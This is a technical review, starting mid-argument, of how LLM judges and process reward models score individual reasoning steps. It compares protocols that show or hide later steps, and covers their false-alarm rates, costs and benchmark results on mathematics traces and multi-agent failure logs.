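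The two results can't both come from one pool of steps with one set of labels, so either the labels or the averaging method must have differed. Perhaps one setup counted every step after the first error as wrong and the other did not. The other three Qwen judges show the same mismatch on GSM8K, so some of the large gain in correctness may come from the scoring.

The setups also use different numbers of calls and samples. CaSE judges each step separately, while the baseline combines eight whole-trace outputs by an unstated method. A majority vote should make the baseline stronger, but keeping the most favourable output could make it much weaker.

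*C2-Faith* (2026), a test of whether judges can tell if reasoning steps follow from one another, partly addresses this question. In one prompt, the judge sees only the earlier steps and decides whether the next step follows. In another, it sees the full chain and looks for any step that doesn't follow. The two prompts therefore differ in the judge's task as well as in how much of the chain it sees.

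*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts, removes the final answer from each trace before judging it, "to avoid bias". But the judge's prompt includes the correct answer. The judge can compare where the reasoning is heading with that answer, so removing the trace's final answer doesn't fully hide the outcome.

### More calls and more false alarms

An older study shows how the number of calls can affect the result. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing nested brackets. At least three people checked each trace for the first four tasks and almost always agreed on the first error. A program labelled most of the bracket traces.

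The judges had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. In one version, they received the whole trace and answered immediately. In another, they received the trace one step at a time, with the earlier steps still visible, and said yes or no to each new step. The first "no" counted as the location of the error. A third version added written reasoning before each yes or no.

GPT-4's overall accuracy was 39.8% with the whole trace, 52.9% step by step, and 43.4% step by step with reasoning. The overall figure hides an important difference, because most of the traces contained errors and false alarms therefore cost little. The next table pools GPT-4's results on the four tasks that people labelled:

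| What GPT-4 received | First error located in faulty traces | Sound traces passed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 42% | 102 of 142 |
| One step at a time | 53% | 96 of 142 |
| One step at a time, with reasoning | 43% | 69 of 142 |

False alarms rose a little when GPT-4 judged each step immediately and a lot when it reasoned first. On the bracket task, which averaged 24.5 steps, the share of sound traces that passed fell from 98% to 79% with immediate judgments and to 14% with reasoning.

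Tyen and colleagues suggest that the number of calls is responsible. If each call has some chance of reporting a mistake, more calls make at least one report more likely. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags a sound step with probability $f$ and correctly flags the first wrong step with probability $d$, and that its verdicts are independent. Then

$$\Pr(\text{passes a sound trace of } n \text{ steps}) = (1-f)^n,$$

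$$\Pr(\text{locates a first error at step } k) = (1-f)^{k-1}d.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step ($f = 0.02$), a judge passes 90% of sound five-step traces but only 62% of those with 24 steps. On the bracket task, false-alarm rates of only about 1% per step without reasoning and 8% with it would be enough to produce GPT-4's fall from 79% to 14%.

GPT-4 had to identify the step with the error in a single token when it saw the whole trace. Judging each step in a separate call gave it one token per step and a simpler question each time. So the gain in finding errors could come from hiding the later steps, from the simpler question or from the added computation.

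Despite the false alarms, GPT-4 still did better overall when it judged one step at a time without reasoning first. By the F1 measure used in ProcessBench, its pooled results give about 60 for this method, compared with about 53 for judging the whole trace and about 46 for reasoning before judging each step. Results varied greatly by task. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging one step at a time raised accuracy on logical deduction from 21% to 75%, but lowered it on word sorting from 36% to 33%.

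These models are old, and newer reasoning judges have done better at this kind of work. Kim and colleagues' comparison on ProcessBench came closer to matching the number of calls. In that comparison, judging each step was ahead by less than 4 points of F1, compared with GPT-4's 13-point gain in overall accuracy.

### Failed agent runs

The problem is harder for agent logs, because someone debugging a failure wants to know which mistake caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 are short logs of 5 to 10 steps from automatically generated systems, and 58 are longer logs of up to 130 steps from a hand-designed system.

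Its labels mark the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If $Z(\tau)$ is 1 when run $\tau$ fails and 0 when it succeeds, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later actions adjusted to match, the decisive error is at

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}.$$

Three experts spent 84 hours deciding where these errors were. Each label depends on how the run would have continued, so a judge can legitimately use later steps as evidence. A judge that sees only the prefix can tell that an action is wrong, but has to guess whether the agents will recover.

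Zhang and colleagues compared three protocols:

- **All at once:** The judge receives the full log and names the responsible agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** The judge receives a growing prefix and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

They ran each protocol with and without the true answer to the task in the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right step, in percent:

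| Protocol | Short logs | Short logs, answer given | Long logs | Long logs, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 16.6 | 24.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Judging step by step beat judging all at once in every column. But without the answer, all three protocols did worse than random choice on the short logs. On the long logs, the differences amount to one to three logs, too few to support a ranking.

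Giving judges the true answer helped every protocol name the responsible agent more often. For the exact step, the table shows two falls and one tie, although the paper says that every result improved. The large gains were on short logs, for step-by-step judging and binary search. A step-by-step judge that has the answer can recognise an action that leads away from the goal without seeing what the agents did next.

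Judges were clearly better at finding the responsible agent when they saw the whole log. On short logs without the answer, GPT-4o named the right agent 51.1% of the time when it saw everything at once and 26.0% of the time when it judged step by step. On long logs, all-at-once judging was also better at finding the general area of the mistake. It scored 43.1%, against 33.6% for step-by-step judging, when Zhang and colleagues accepted any step within five of the right one. They attribute its weakness at finding the exact step to the difficulty of finding one detail in a long text, which would hurt a judge even if the later steps didn't affect its opinion of the earlier ones.

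The prompts differ too. In the all-at-once version, the judge learns that the agents got the problem wrong and has to blame one of them. In the step-by-step version, it has to decide whether an "ongoing" conversation contains a mistake at all, with an instruction not to be overly critical.

### The same protocols with newer judges

In August 2026, *CatchBench* reported results for the same three protocols on the 126 short logs with ten judges. The table shows the share of logs in which each judge named the right step, in percent:

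| Judge | All at once | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 | 39.7 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 38.1 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5 | 31.7 | 40.5 |
| Gemini | 35.7 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.9 | 25.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.3 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.6 | 23.0 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Small | 13.5 | 19.0 | 21.4 |
| Nova Micro | 12.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

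The seven strongest judges did better when they saw the whole log than when they judged step by step, and the three weakest did worse. This fits the idea that weak judges benefit most from a restricted view, but the gaps for the weak judges were only 2 to 6 points, and all three confidence intervals include zero. Among the strong judges, Llama-3.3-70B had the clearest loss from judging step by step, at 11.1 points (confidence interval 2.4 to 19.8).

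The largest difference in the table is Qwen3-32B's 22-point drop under binary search. Each binary-search prompt still includes a stretch of the log on both sides of the dividing point, so leakage alone can't explain the drop. A judge that picks the wrong half early on can't recover, because it never returns to the other half.

The judges also saw different amounts of each step. CatchBench cut each step to 1,500 characters for all-at-once judging, 1,200 for step-by-step judging and 900 for binary search. If a mistake came late in a long step, the protocols that hid other steps may have cut it off as well.

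*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven still smaller models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on part of the same data. On 63 short logs, six of the seven did better when they saw the whole log than when they judged step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 20.6% with the whole log and 7.9% step by step. On 28 long logs, step-by-step judging was better for three models, worse for one and level for three, with differences of one or two logs. If small models were generally the most vulnerable to leakage from later steps, they should have done better step by step on the short logs too. However, most of these models performed close to random choice, so they are a poor test of subtle effects.

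Zheng and colleagues also tested a scorer that can't use later steps. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the failing step from a model's internal activations at the last token of each step. These models process text from left to right, so those activations can't depend on what follows. On the short logs, the probes picked the right step 36.5% to 47.6% of the time, while no prompt for the same models did better than 23.8%.

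Unlike the prompted judges, the probes had the advantage of training on other labelled logs from the benchmark. They may have learned where errors tend to occur as well as what they look like. Still, after training on similar failures, the probes could often locate the error using only the text up to the step being judged. The poor results of prompted step-by-step judges therefore don't prove that the evidence they needed was in the later steps.

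### What each protocol costs

The protocols differ a good deal in cost. Take a log of ten steps with its error at step 6, and assume that the judge makes no mistakes:

| Protocol | Calls | Steps processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 10 |
| Whole trace, eight outputs | 8 | 80 |
| Binary search | 4 | About 19 |
| Step by step, stopping at the first error | 6 | 21 |
| Every step, without stopping | 10 | 55 |

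CaSE corresponds to the last row. If the judge scores relevance, coherence and correctness in separate calls, the number of calls rises to 30. For a log of $n$ steps with an error at step $k$, stopping early takes $k$ calls and processes $k(k+1)/2$ steps, so the number of steps processed grows quickly when the error comes late. Binary search takes about $\log_2 n$ calls and processes fewer than $2n$ steps.

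On the long Who&When logs, Zhang and colleagues found that all-at-once judging used an average of 17,106 tokens, binary search 34,659 and step-by-step judging 87,720. They also tried combining two methods, with the judge naming the responsible agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps one at a time. This combination found the exact step in 12.3% of logs, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step judging alone, but used 149,177 tokens. With that many tokens available, a fair comparison would also let the all-at-once judge vote several times, since eight of its verdicts would use slightly fewer tokens.

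### Judging while the agent is still working

A judge used as a guardrail, to stop an agent before it takes a harmful action, must decide from what has happened so far. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this situation from customer-service and data-analysis tasks. For each step, the judge saw the agent's output and the information the agent had at the time, including its list of tools. It did not see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones.

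Three experienced data scientists then reviewed 1,131 flags that the judges had raised, in 225 runs. They labelled each flag as fully right, right about the location but poorly explained, or unjustified:

| Judge | Flags | Fully right | Right location, poor explanation | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
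| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning mode | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

More reasoning cut GPT-OSS-120B's share of unjustified flags from 41% to 16%. In Tyen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 raised more false alarms when it reasoned at each step. A good enough judge can therefore make many separate judgments without raising many false alarms, though the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison.

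Counsel measures only whether the judges' flags were right. Nobody checked the steps the judges passed, so the share of errors they missed is unknown. Qwen3-235B's low rate of unjustified flags may partly reflect a higher threshold for flagging, since it raised far fewer flags than the other two judges. Pisupati and colleagues also never showed judges the whole record, so the dataset can't show whether hiding the later steps made the flags better or worse.

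The human reviewers saw the whole record, including what happened after each flagged step. This gave them evidence that a judge could not have had, but it also exposed their labels to hindsight. Suppose an agent skips a check it should make, and a later message makes the check unnecessary. A judge that flagged the omission was right given the steps it was shown, but a reviewer who has read the later message may call the flag unjustified. Tyen and colleagues' annotators also saw the target answer, and were warned that a trace could reach it through a mistake. Their tasks were simple enough to check mechanically, so hindsight probably mattered little. It could matter more in customer service, where reviewers must decide what the agent should have done at the time.

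## When do later steps help a scorer?

Scorers sometimes miss a mistake that later steps expose. In trace B, the generator flags its own error in the next line. A contradiction, such as a trace ending up with −15 litres of water, also shows that an earlier step is wrong, but not which one.

Other steps look doubtful only because their justification comes later. Suppose a trace for the tank problem begins "try 45 litres" and continues "a quarter of 60 is 15, and 15 + 45 = 60, so 45 is right". A judge that sees only the first step sees an unsupported guess, but a judge that sees both can recognise guess-and-check, which is a sound method.

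In the GPRM paper, Zhang and colleagues base much of their argument on backtracking. Reasoning models often try an approach, find a problem and turn back. A step that looks flawed may lead to the solution, but a scorer that sees only the prefix may mistake it for the first error.

### How a repair changes the labels

Whether such a step really is an error depends on the definition. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, wrote two labelling rules for traces that contain corrections. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. The table compares the labels that trace B gets under these and three other definitions:

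| Source of the definition | Step 1, the false quarter | Step 2, the correction | Step 3, the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong | Right | Right |
| *SCOPE-RL* | Not an error | Not an error | Not an error |

Only *SCOPE-RL* requires the scorer to see step 2 before labeling step 1. Under the other definitions, the false statement counts as an error whatever follows it, so backtracking alone is no reason to show the scorer later steps.

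Backtracking does cause trouble for existing PRMs, though. Yang and colleagues collected solutions with right final answers, some free of errors and some with errors that the model later corrected. They then measured how often three PRMs accepted each kind:

| PRM | Error-free solutions accepted | Repaired solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
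| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Part of the gap may come from length, since a repaired solution probably has more steps and so more chances of a low score.

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to train a PRM on solutions that a reasoning model had labeled under their two rules. This PRM still scores each step from the prefix, without seeing later steps. On MATH-500, Best-of-64 with this PRM reached 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the best of five others. They ranked traces by the score of the final step, which is based on the whole trace, including any correction. So a prefix-only scorer can give credit for a correction once it has happened, as long as the aggregation rule doesn't penalize the trace for the earlier low score.

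Later steps can also help to label earlier ones. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from hard Monte Carlo labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one completion from it succeeds. They then had a language model read each successful completion, and stopped counting it in the step's favour if it explicitly corrected the step. For example, a completion that starts from "a quarter of 60 is 20", corrects it and reaches 45 would count as a failure for that first step.

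With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this change raised the labels' F1 against human labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the completions. A PRM trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4, and further training that revised doubtful labels raised the average to 57.4. The PRM itself sees only prefixes, but the judge uses a later correction as evidence against the earlier step instead of excusing the step because it was corrected.

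### How often models repair their mistakes

The argument from backtracking also assumes that later steps often correct earlier ones. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that what reasoning models write after first reaching a candidate answer mostly confirms that answer and rarely changes it. The finding doesn't cover corrections made before the first answer, such as the one in trace B.

*FoE* (2026) examined how reasoning models respond to their own errors. Within the first solution in a trace, 67.1% of responses were true corrections, 32.4% fake corrections and 0.5% refusals to correct. In the further solutions that models often write after the first, fake corrections and refusals outnumbered true corrections. A scorer that encounters "wait, that is wrong" in a later step therefore still has to check whether the new version is better.

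### Reading a trace in both directions

BiPRM, a bidirectional process reward model from August 2025 that its developers revised in 2026, scores every trace twice. One pass reads the steps in their normal order. The other reads the problem and then the steps from last to first, so that it has already processed the ending when it reaches an early step. If $R_\rightarrow$ and $R_\leftarrow$ are the two scores, the combined score for step $t$ of a trace with $T$ steps is

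$$r_t = \sigma_t\,R_\rightarrow(s_t \mid x, s_1,\ldots,s_{t-1}) + (1-\sigma_t)\,R_\leftarrow(s_t \mid x, s_T,\ldots,s_{t+1}).$$

A small added network learns the weight $\sigma_t$, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the forward pass gives the first step of trace A 0.3, and the reversed pass, which has already processed the right answer, gives it 0.6. With $\sigma_1 = 0.4$, the combined score is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.48. BiPRM learned to give more weight to the reversed pass for early steps and to the forward pass for late ones, so each step's score depends more on the pass with more context.

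The developers tested it in Best-of-N on 54 combinations of base model, training objective, generator and problem set, with N from 8 to 128. Compared with forward-only PRMs trained in the same way, the average relative gain was 10.6%. Two passes need about twice the computation, so they also compared BiPRM with pairs of PRMs that read in the same direction. The table averages their results over 12 settings with one base model:

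| Scorer | Best-of-N accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | 46.9 |
| One reversed pass | 46.3 |
| Two forward PRMs, averaged | 47.7 |
| Two reversed PRMs, averaged | 47.7 |
| Forward and reversed, equal weights | 49.8 |
| Forward and reversed, learned weights | 50.9 |

On its own, the reversed pass is no better than the forward pass. Combining the two beats a single forward pass by 4.0 points and a pair of forward PRMs by 3.2, so most of the gain comes from the second direction rather than the extra computation.

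However, both the training and the test favour a scorer that sees the ending. The training labels come from Math-Shepherd, so they forecast success, and the actual ending is a strong clue to whether a solution succeeds. Best-of-N accuracy depends only on final answers. A scorer could do well on both by letting the final answer influence every step's score, as in the example with trace A.

ProcessBench is a better test because human experts labelled its errors. The next table averages F1 over three training objectives for the same base model, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

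| Problem set | Forward only | BiPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| MATH | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.3 | 21.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 30.2 |

BiPRM was ahead in all 12 comparisons behind these averages, which is stronger evidence than the selection results. But both scorers are poor at the task. By comparison, the PRM trained on human labels that Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested had an average F1 of 56.5. The developers also report an average relative gain of 37.7%, but very low starting scores inflate that figure. In one OlympiadBench comparison, for example, F1 rose from 13.3 to 32.9, a gain of 147%. The overall average F1 rose by 23%.

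In one published example, a trace works out the first terms of a sequence as 1, 3, 7 and 15, and then conjectures that the general term is 2*n* − 1. The forward pass scored this step 1.00, the reversed pass scored it 0.29, and the combined score was 0.31. The later steps helped here only because the forward scorer was weak. A careful scorer could have found the error from the prefix alone, because the formula gives 5 for the third term, not 7.

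In the other example, a trace drops a factor of 2 while simplifying an equation, and the later steps follow consistently from the result. The reversed pass gave the faulty step a score of 0.63, presumably because the later steps fit it well. The forward pass gave it 0.01, which lowered the combined score to 0.18.

### The Global Perspective PRM

Zhang and colleagues built GPRM, a language model that receives all the later steps as text and writes an analysis before its verdict. For step $i$ of a trace with $n$ steps, the verdict is

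$$\hat{y}_i = g\big(x,\ (s_1,\hat{y}_1),\ldots,(s_{i-1},\hat{y}_{i-1}),\ s_i,\ s_{i+1},\ldots,s_n\big).$$

The input contains the problem, the earlier steps with GPRM's own verdicts on them, the current step and everything after it. The analysis makes four checks:

- **Look back:** Is the step consistent with the earlier ones?
- **Look ahead:** Do later steps make reasonable use of it?
- **Self-check:** Are its logic and calculations correct?
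- **Problem alignment:** Does it still serve the original problem?

GPRM then marks the step correct or incorrect and adds that verdict to the history before judging the next step. In trace A, the self-check should reject "a quarter of 60 is 20", so when GPRM judges step 2, the history would already show that the figure used there is wrong. Because GPRM relies on earlier verdicts, a wrong verdict on an early step can also cause it to misjudge later ones.

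GPRM's training had two stages. For the first, a large teacher model inserted errors into solutions, carried their effects through the later steps and wrote analyses for GPRM to imitate. The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard cases from PRM800K.

After both stages, the 4-billion-parameter GPRM scored 73.9 on PRMBench and 74.3 on ProcessBench. Its ProcessBench score is level with that of GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter scorer that also reasons before its verdict but isn't given later steps. The two scorers' accuracies on faulty and fault-free traces differ by at most 1.3 points across the four problem sets. GPRM is smaller, but it also has a newer base model, so later steps may not be the reason it matches GenPRM.

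### What the ablation measured

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the input from the version of GPRM that had completed only the first training stage:

| What GPRM receives besides the problem and the steps so far | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts and later steps | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Earlier verdicts only | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| Later steps only | 61.1 | 69.8 |
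| Neither | 57.0 | 66.2 |

Removing the later steps lowered the scorer's performance by 16.0 points on ProcessBench but by only 1.3 points on PRMBench. The ProcessBench difference is the largest published benefit from showing a scorer the later steps. In the CaSE results, by contrast, judges improved when Do and colleagues hid those steps.

The 16.0-point gain depends on the earlier verdicts. Without them, adding later steps raised the ProcessBench score by only 4.1 points, from 57.0 to 61.1. Earlier verdicts also didn't raise that score unless GPRM had the later steps too. Each input seems to make the other more useful, or else GPRM handles one badly when the other is missing.

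A bigger problem is that the ablated GPRM was probably the same trained model with part of its input missing. The paper describes no retraining for the ablation, and its cost analysis compares the "identical" model with and without later steps. Both training stages used the full input, so the field for later steps was empty only at the last step of a trace. When the same field is empty at step 2 of 8, GPRM may treat the solution as finished and reject it for not answering the problem.

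A fair test would train a second model from the start without later steps. The BiPRM paper did this for its forward-only baselines, and the difference on ProcessBench was 5.6 points. BiPRM is a different and much weaker scorer than GPRM, so this result doesn't estimate how much GPRM would lose, but it shows that the gap can be far smaller when the comparison model is retrained.

Extra false alarms would also help explain why the two benchmarks disagree. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer finds the first error, so one false alarm on an early step makes the scorer fail the whole trace. PRMBench tests the scorer on every step. Its traces average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and its metric, PRMScore, averages the F1 scores for right and wrong steps.

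If a scorer that catches 60% of wrong steps starts flagging 5% of sound steps instead of 1%, its ProcessBench F1 would fall from 71 to 58, assuming that sound traces have eight steps and first errors occur at step 4. Its score on an average PRMBench trace would fall only from 84 to 79. Zhang and colleagues report a similar kind of failure in GPRM, which put the error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without later steps, compared with 15.7% with them.

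They attribute most of that improvement to detours that GPRM no longer penalises. ProcessBench seems unlikely to contain many detours, because its solutions come from Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier and average only five to nine steps. The paper doesn't report how many repaired steps there were among the cases that improved.

### Right answers after faulty steps

GPRM might also use the final answer as a shortcut. PRM800K cuts each trace off at its first error, so a teacher model wrote the missing continuations for the reinforcement-learning stage. Zhang and colleagues kept only the continuations that reached a wrong answer. In this data, a faulty step never leads to a right answer, so GPRM could learn that a right answer means the trace has no faulty steps. The filter also removes the traces that the argument from backtracking is about, those like trace B in which the generator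 corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer.

The ablation used the model from before this stage, so the filter can't explain the 16.0 points. The first stage might still teach a weaker version of the shortcut, because a teacher that carries an error through the later steps will usually end with a wrong answer.

ProcessBench rewards this shortcut. All 1,700 of its traces with wrong answers contain an error, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the rare exceptions. Of the 1,700 traces with right answers, 1,179 are sound and 521 are faulty. A scorer that passed every trace with a right answer and located the errors in all the rest would average an F1 of 88.8, above o1-mini's 87.9. Yet it would miss every trace that, like trace A, contains an error but reaches the right answer.

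Seeing later steps helps a scorer less on PRMBench, since some of the benchmark's altered solutions keep the right answer. In one example from Song and colleagues, the solution uses a formula for the sum of two sines where it needs their product, then switches approach and still reaches the correct value, 1/8. Redundant steps don't necessarily change the answer either. This may be another reason GPRM's performance on PRMBench dropped so little without the later steps.

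The most direct check would compare GPRM's accuracy with and without later steps on the 521 faulty traces with right answers. The paper doesn't report this, but the Omni-MATH results set a lower limit. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model located the error in 532 (70.1%) of 759 faulty traces. Only 500 of the 759 have wrong answers, so the model must have located the error in at least 32 of the 259 with right answers.

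The true number is probably much higher than this lower limit. If GPRM found 80% of the errors in traces with wrong final answers, it must have found about half of the errors in traces with correct ones. GPRM therefore doesn't depend entirely on the final answer, but this limit doesn't show whether later steps made it better or worse at catching these errors. ProcessBench records whether each final answer is correct, so anyone with GPRM's verdicts could calculate the true number without new labels.

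### What later steps cost

The cost of showing later steps depends on whether they already exist. Zhang and colleagues measured it for three uses of GPRM:

| Use | Tokens per problem, without later steps | Tokens per problem, with later steps | Increase | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a finished trace | 17,555 | 19,253 | 9.6% | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| Best-of-8 | 140,442 | 162,755 | 15.9% | 47.8 | 50.0 |
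| Step-by-step search | 152,327 | 261,532 | 71.7% | 48.6 | 55.0 |

For finished traces, where the score is the mean of two benchmark results, the published gain of 11.0 points seems too large. Its baseline of 61.6 matches the GPRM that had neither later steps nor earlier verdicts (the mean of 66.2 and 57.0). Removing only the later steps gives a mean of 64.0, which would reduce the gain to 8.6 points.

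The other two rows give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In Best-of-8, GPRM scored 50.0% when it used later steps. Without them, it did about as well as majority vote, which scored 48.0%. R-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter scorer that doesn't use later steps, scored 49.6%.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* points out that prefix-only scores suit search, where the scorer has to assess a partial solution before its continuation exists. Using later steps during search takes a lot of compute because the generator has to write them first. GPRM does this by having the generator complete all eight candidates at every step. It then uses each completion to help score that candidate's current step, keeps one candidate that it judges correct and repeats the process.

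The 6.4-point gain in search is the largest gain in final-answer accuracy, but it doesn't show that GPRM judges validity better. Each completion is a sample of where a step leads, so the score is also a forecast, which is useful in a search. The generator also produces more tokens during search, enough for nearly 13 complete traces at the Best-of-8 rate of about 20,000 tokens per trace. The paper doesn't compare the two methods with equal numbers of tokens.

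### Later steps that bring new evidence

In a mathematics trace, the later steps are more text from the same generator. An agent's log also contains the results of its actions, such as an error message or the contents of a file. These results can show whether an earlier action worked, which even a perfect scorer might not be able to tell from the prefix alone.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, tested different kinds of feedback on agents' work in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 long tasks in a computer terminal. An agent attempted a task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview assessed the attempt without knowing whether it had passed, and the agent then started again with that feedback. One method assessed all the actions in a single call with the whole log in view. Another made a separate call for each action and hid its result and everything after it. The table shows the share of attempts that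 passed, in percent:

| Feedback | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 44.6 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| Each action, later events hidden | 42.7 | 65.4 | 73.0 | 46.8 |
| All actions, whole log in view | 44.6 | 62.1 | 73.0 | 47.9 |
| DENSE | 52.4 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 50.9 |

Neither of the two simpler methods was consistently better. Seeing the whole log helped slightly with two agents, made no difference with GPT-5.5, and hurt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, by eight attempts out of 243. The two methods also used different numbers of calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later events.

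DENSE, which did best with all four agents, also uses the whole log but treats later events more strictly. It groups the actions into subtasks and keeps a list of unresolved problems for each. If an early check finds that a summary file is missing, the problem stays on the list until a later observation shows that it has been fixed, for example when the agent writes the file and reads back the correct total. DENSE also condenses repeated attempts and gives more detail on unfinished work, so this rule may account for only part of its lead.

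## Can a step be checked from its premises alone?

A judge can often check a step from its premises alone, meaning the few earlier statements and facts from the problem that the step relies on. Like prefix-only judging, this hides the ending of the trace, but it also leaves out irrelevant earlier steps. However, a model first has to identify the premises, and a mistake in doing so can make the check invalid.

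### The procedure on trace A

The method has four stages: find each step's premises, restate the step so that it makes sense without the rest of the trace, check whether it follows, and combine the verdicts. For trace A, the judge would get two separate questions:

| Step | Premises | Claim to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank holds 60 litres and is a quarter full. | It contains 20 litres. | False, it contains 15. |
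| 2 | The tank holds 60 litres and contains 20. | Filling it takes 60 − 20 = 45 litres. | False, it takes 40. |

The judge can find each error without being able to tell that the trace ends on the right answer. The second claim contains the number 45, but the judge is no longer given the fact that the tank is a quarter full, so it can't work out that 45 is the answer to the original problem. A prefix-only judge is still given the problem and might accept step 2 because 45 matches the answer.

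To combine the verdicts, let $v_k$ be 1 if step $k$ follows from its premises and 0 if not, and let $P_k$ be the earlier steps among those premises. The step is sound if

$$V_k = v_k \prod_{j \in P_k} V_j$$

equals 1. If trace A had continued with "60 − 20 = 40", that step would have $v_2 = 1$ but $V_2 = 0$, because step 1 fails.

The result for Trace B depends on which premises the model lists. Step 2 mentions the false quarter only to reject it. If the model still lists step 1 as a premise, the formula fails the correction and the answer as well as the slip. If it lists only the facts from the problem, step 1 fails and the other two steps pass.

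### Listing the premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had the generator list the premises itself. It numbered the facts in the problem and then wrote each step with the numbers of the statements it used. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model, checked the steps, and a trace passed only if every step did. The table gives average results over six sets of 100 traces, half of them sound, in percent:

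| What the judge receives | Sound traces accepted | Faulty traces rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trace at once | 97 | 7 | 52 |
| Each step with all earlier statements | 66 | 48 | 57 |
| Each step with its listed premises | 85 | 54 | 69 |

The last two rows can be compared fairly directly, since both use one call per step and the same style of prompt. Leaving out irrelevant statements mainly reduced false alarms. It made no difference on a task of joining the last letters of words, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Without a worked example in the prompt, the average for listed premises fell from 69% to 53%.

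Most traces don't come with numbered premises. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model call to find them in ordinary traces. On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises, and 86% of those it listed were needed. On MATH, it found 90%, and 69% of those it listed were needed. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a valid step look unsupported.

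With these premises, GPT-4o classified steps more accurately than it did with the full prefix, at 79.8% against 68.5% on GSM8K and 76.5% against 66.5% on MATH. But the kinds of step that improved make this less impressive. These are GPT-4o's results on GSM8K traces with wrong final answers:

| Kind of step | Full prefix | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Contains its own error | 48.2% | 55.1% |
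| Valid, but relies on an earlier error | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Most of the gain is in the last row. With the full prefix, the judge had to identify inherited errors itself. In the premise method, a program found them by following the links between steps. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the program rather than from the narrower context.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven models on four problem sets. Average accuracy fell only for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, from 60.2% to 54.9%, because the model rejected many more steps in traces with right answers.

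### Rewriting a proof into modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rewrite the whole proof before checking it, using the structure of a formal proof but ordinary mathematical language. They divide the proof into modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. Modules can use one another's conclusions, but not circularly.

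The same model does all the work, in separate calls:

1. It rewrites the solution as a theorem supported by propositions and lemmas. Further calls compare each module with the original, and the model gets up to three attempts at a faithful version.
2. It checks each module in its own call. It assumes that the earlier results the module may use are true, but has to confirm that their conditions hold.
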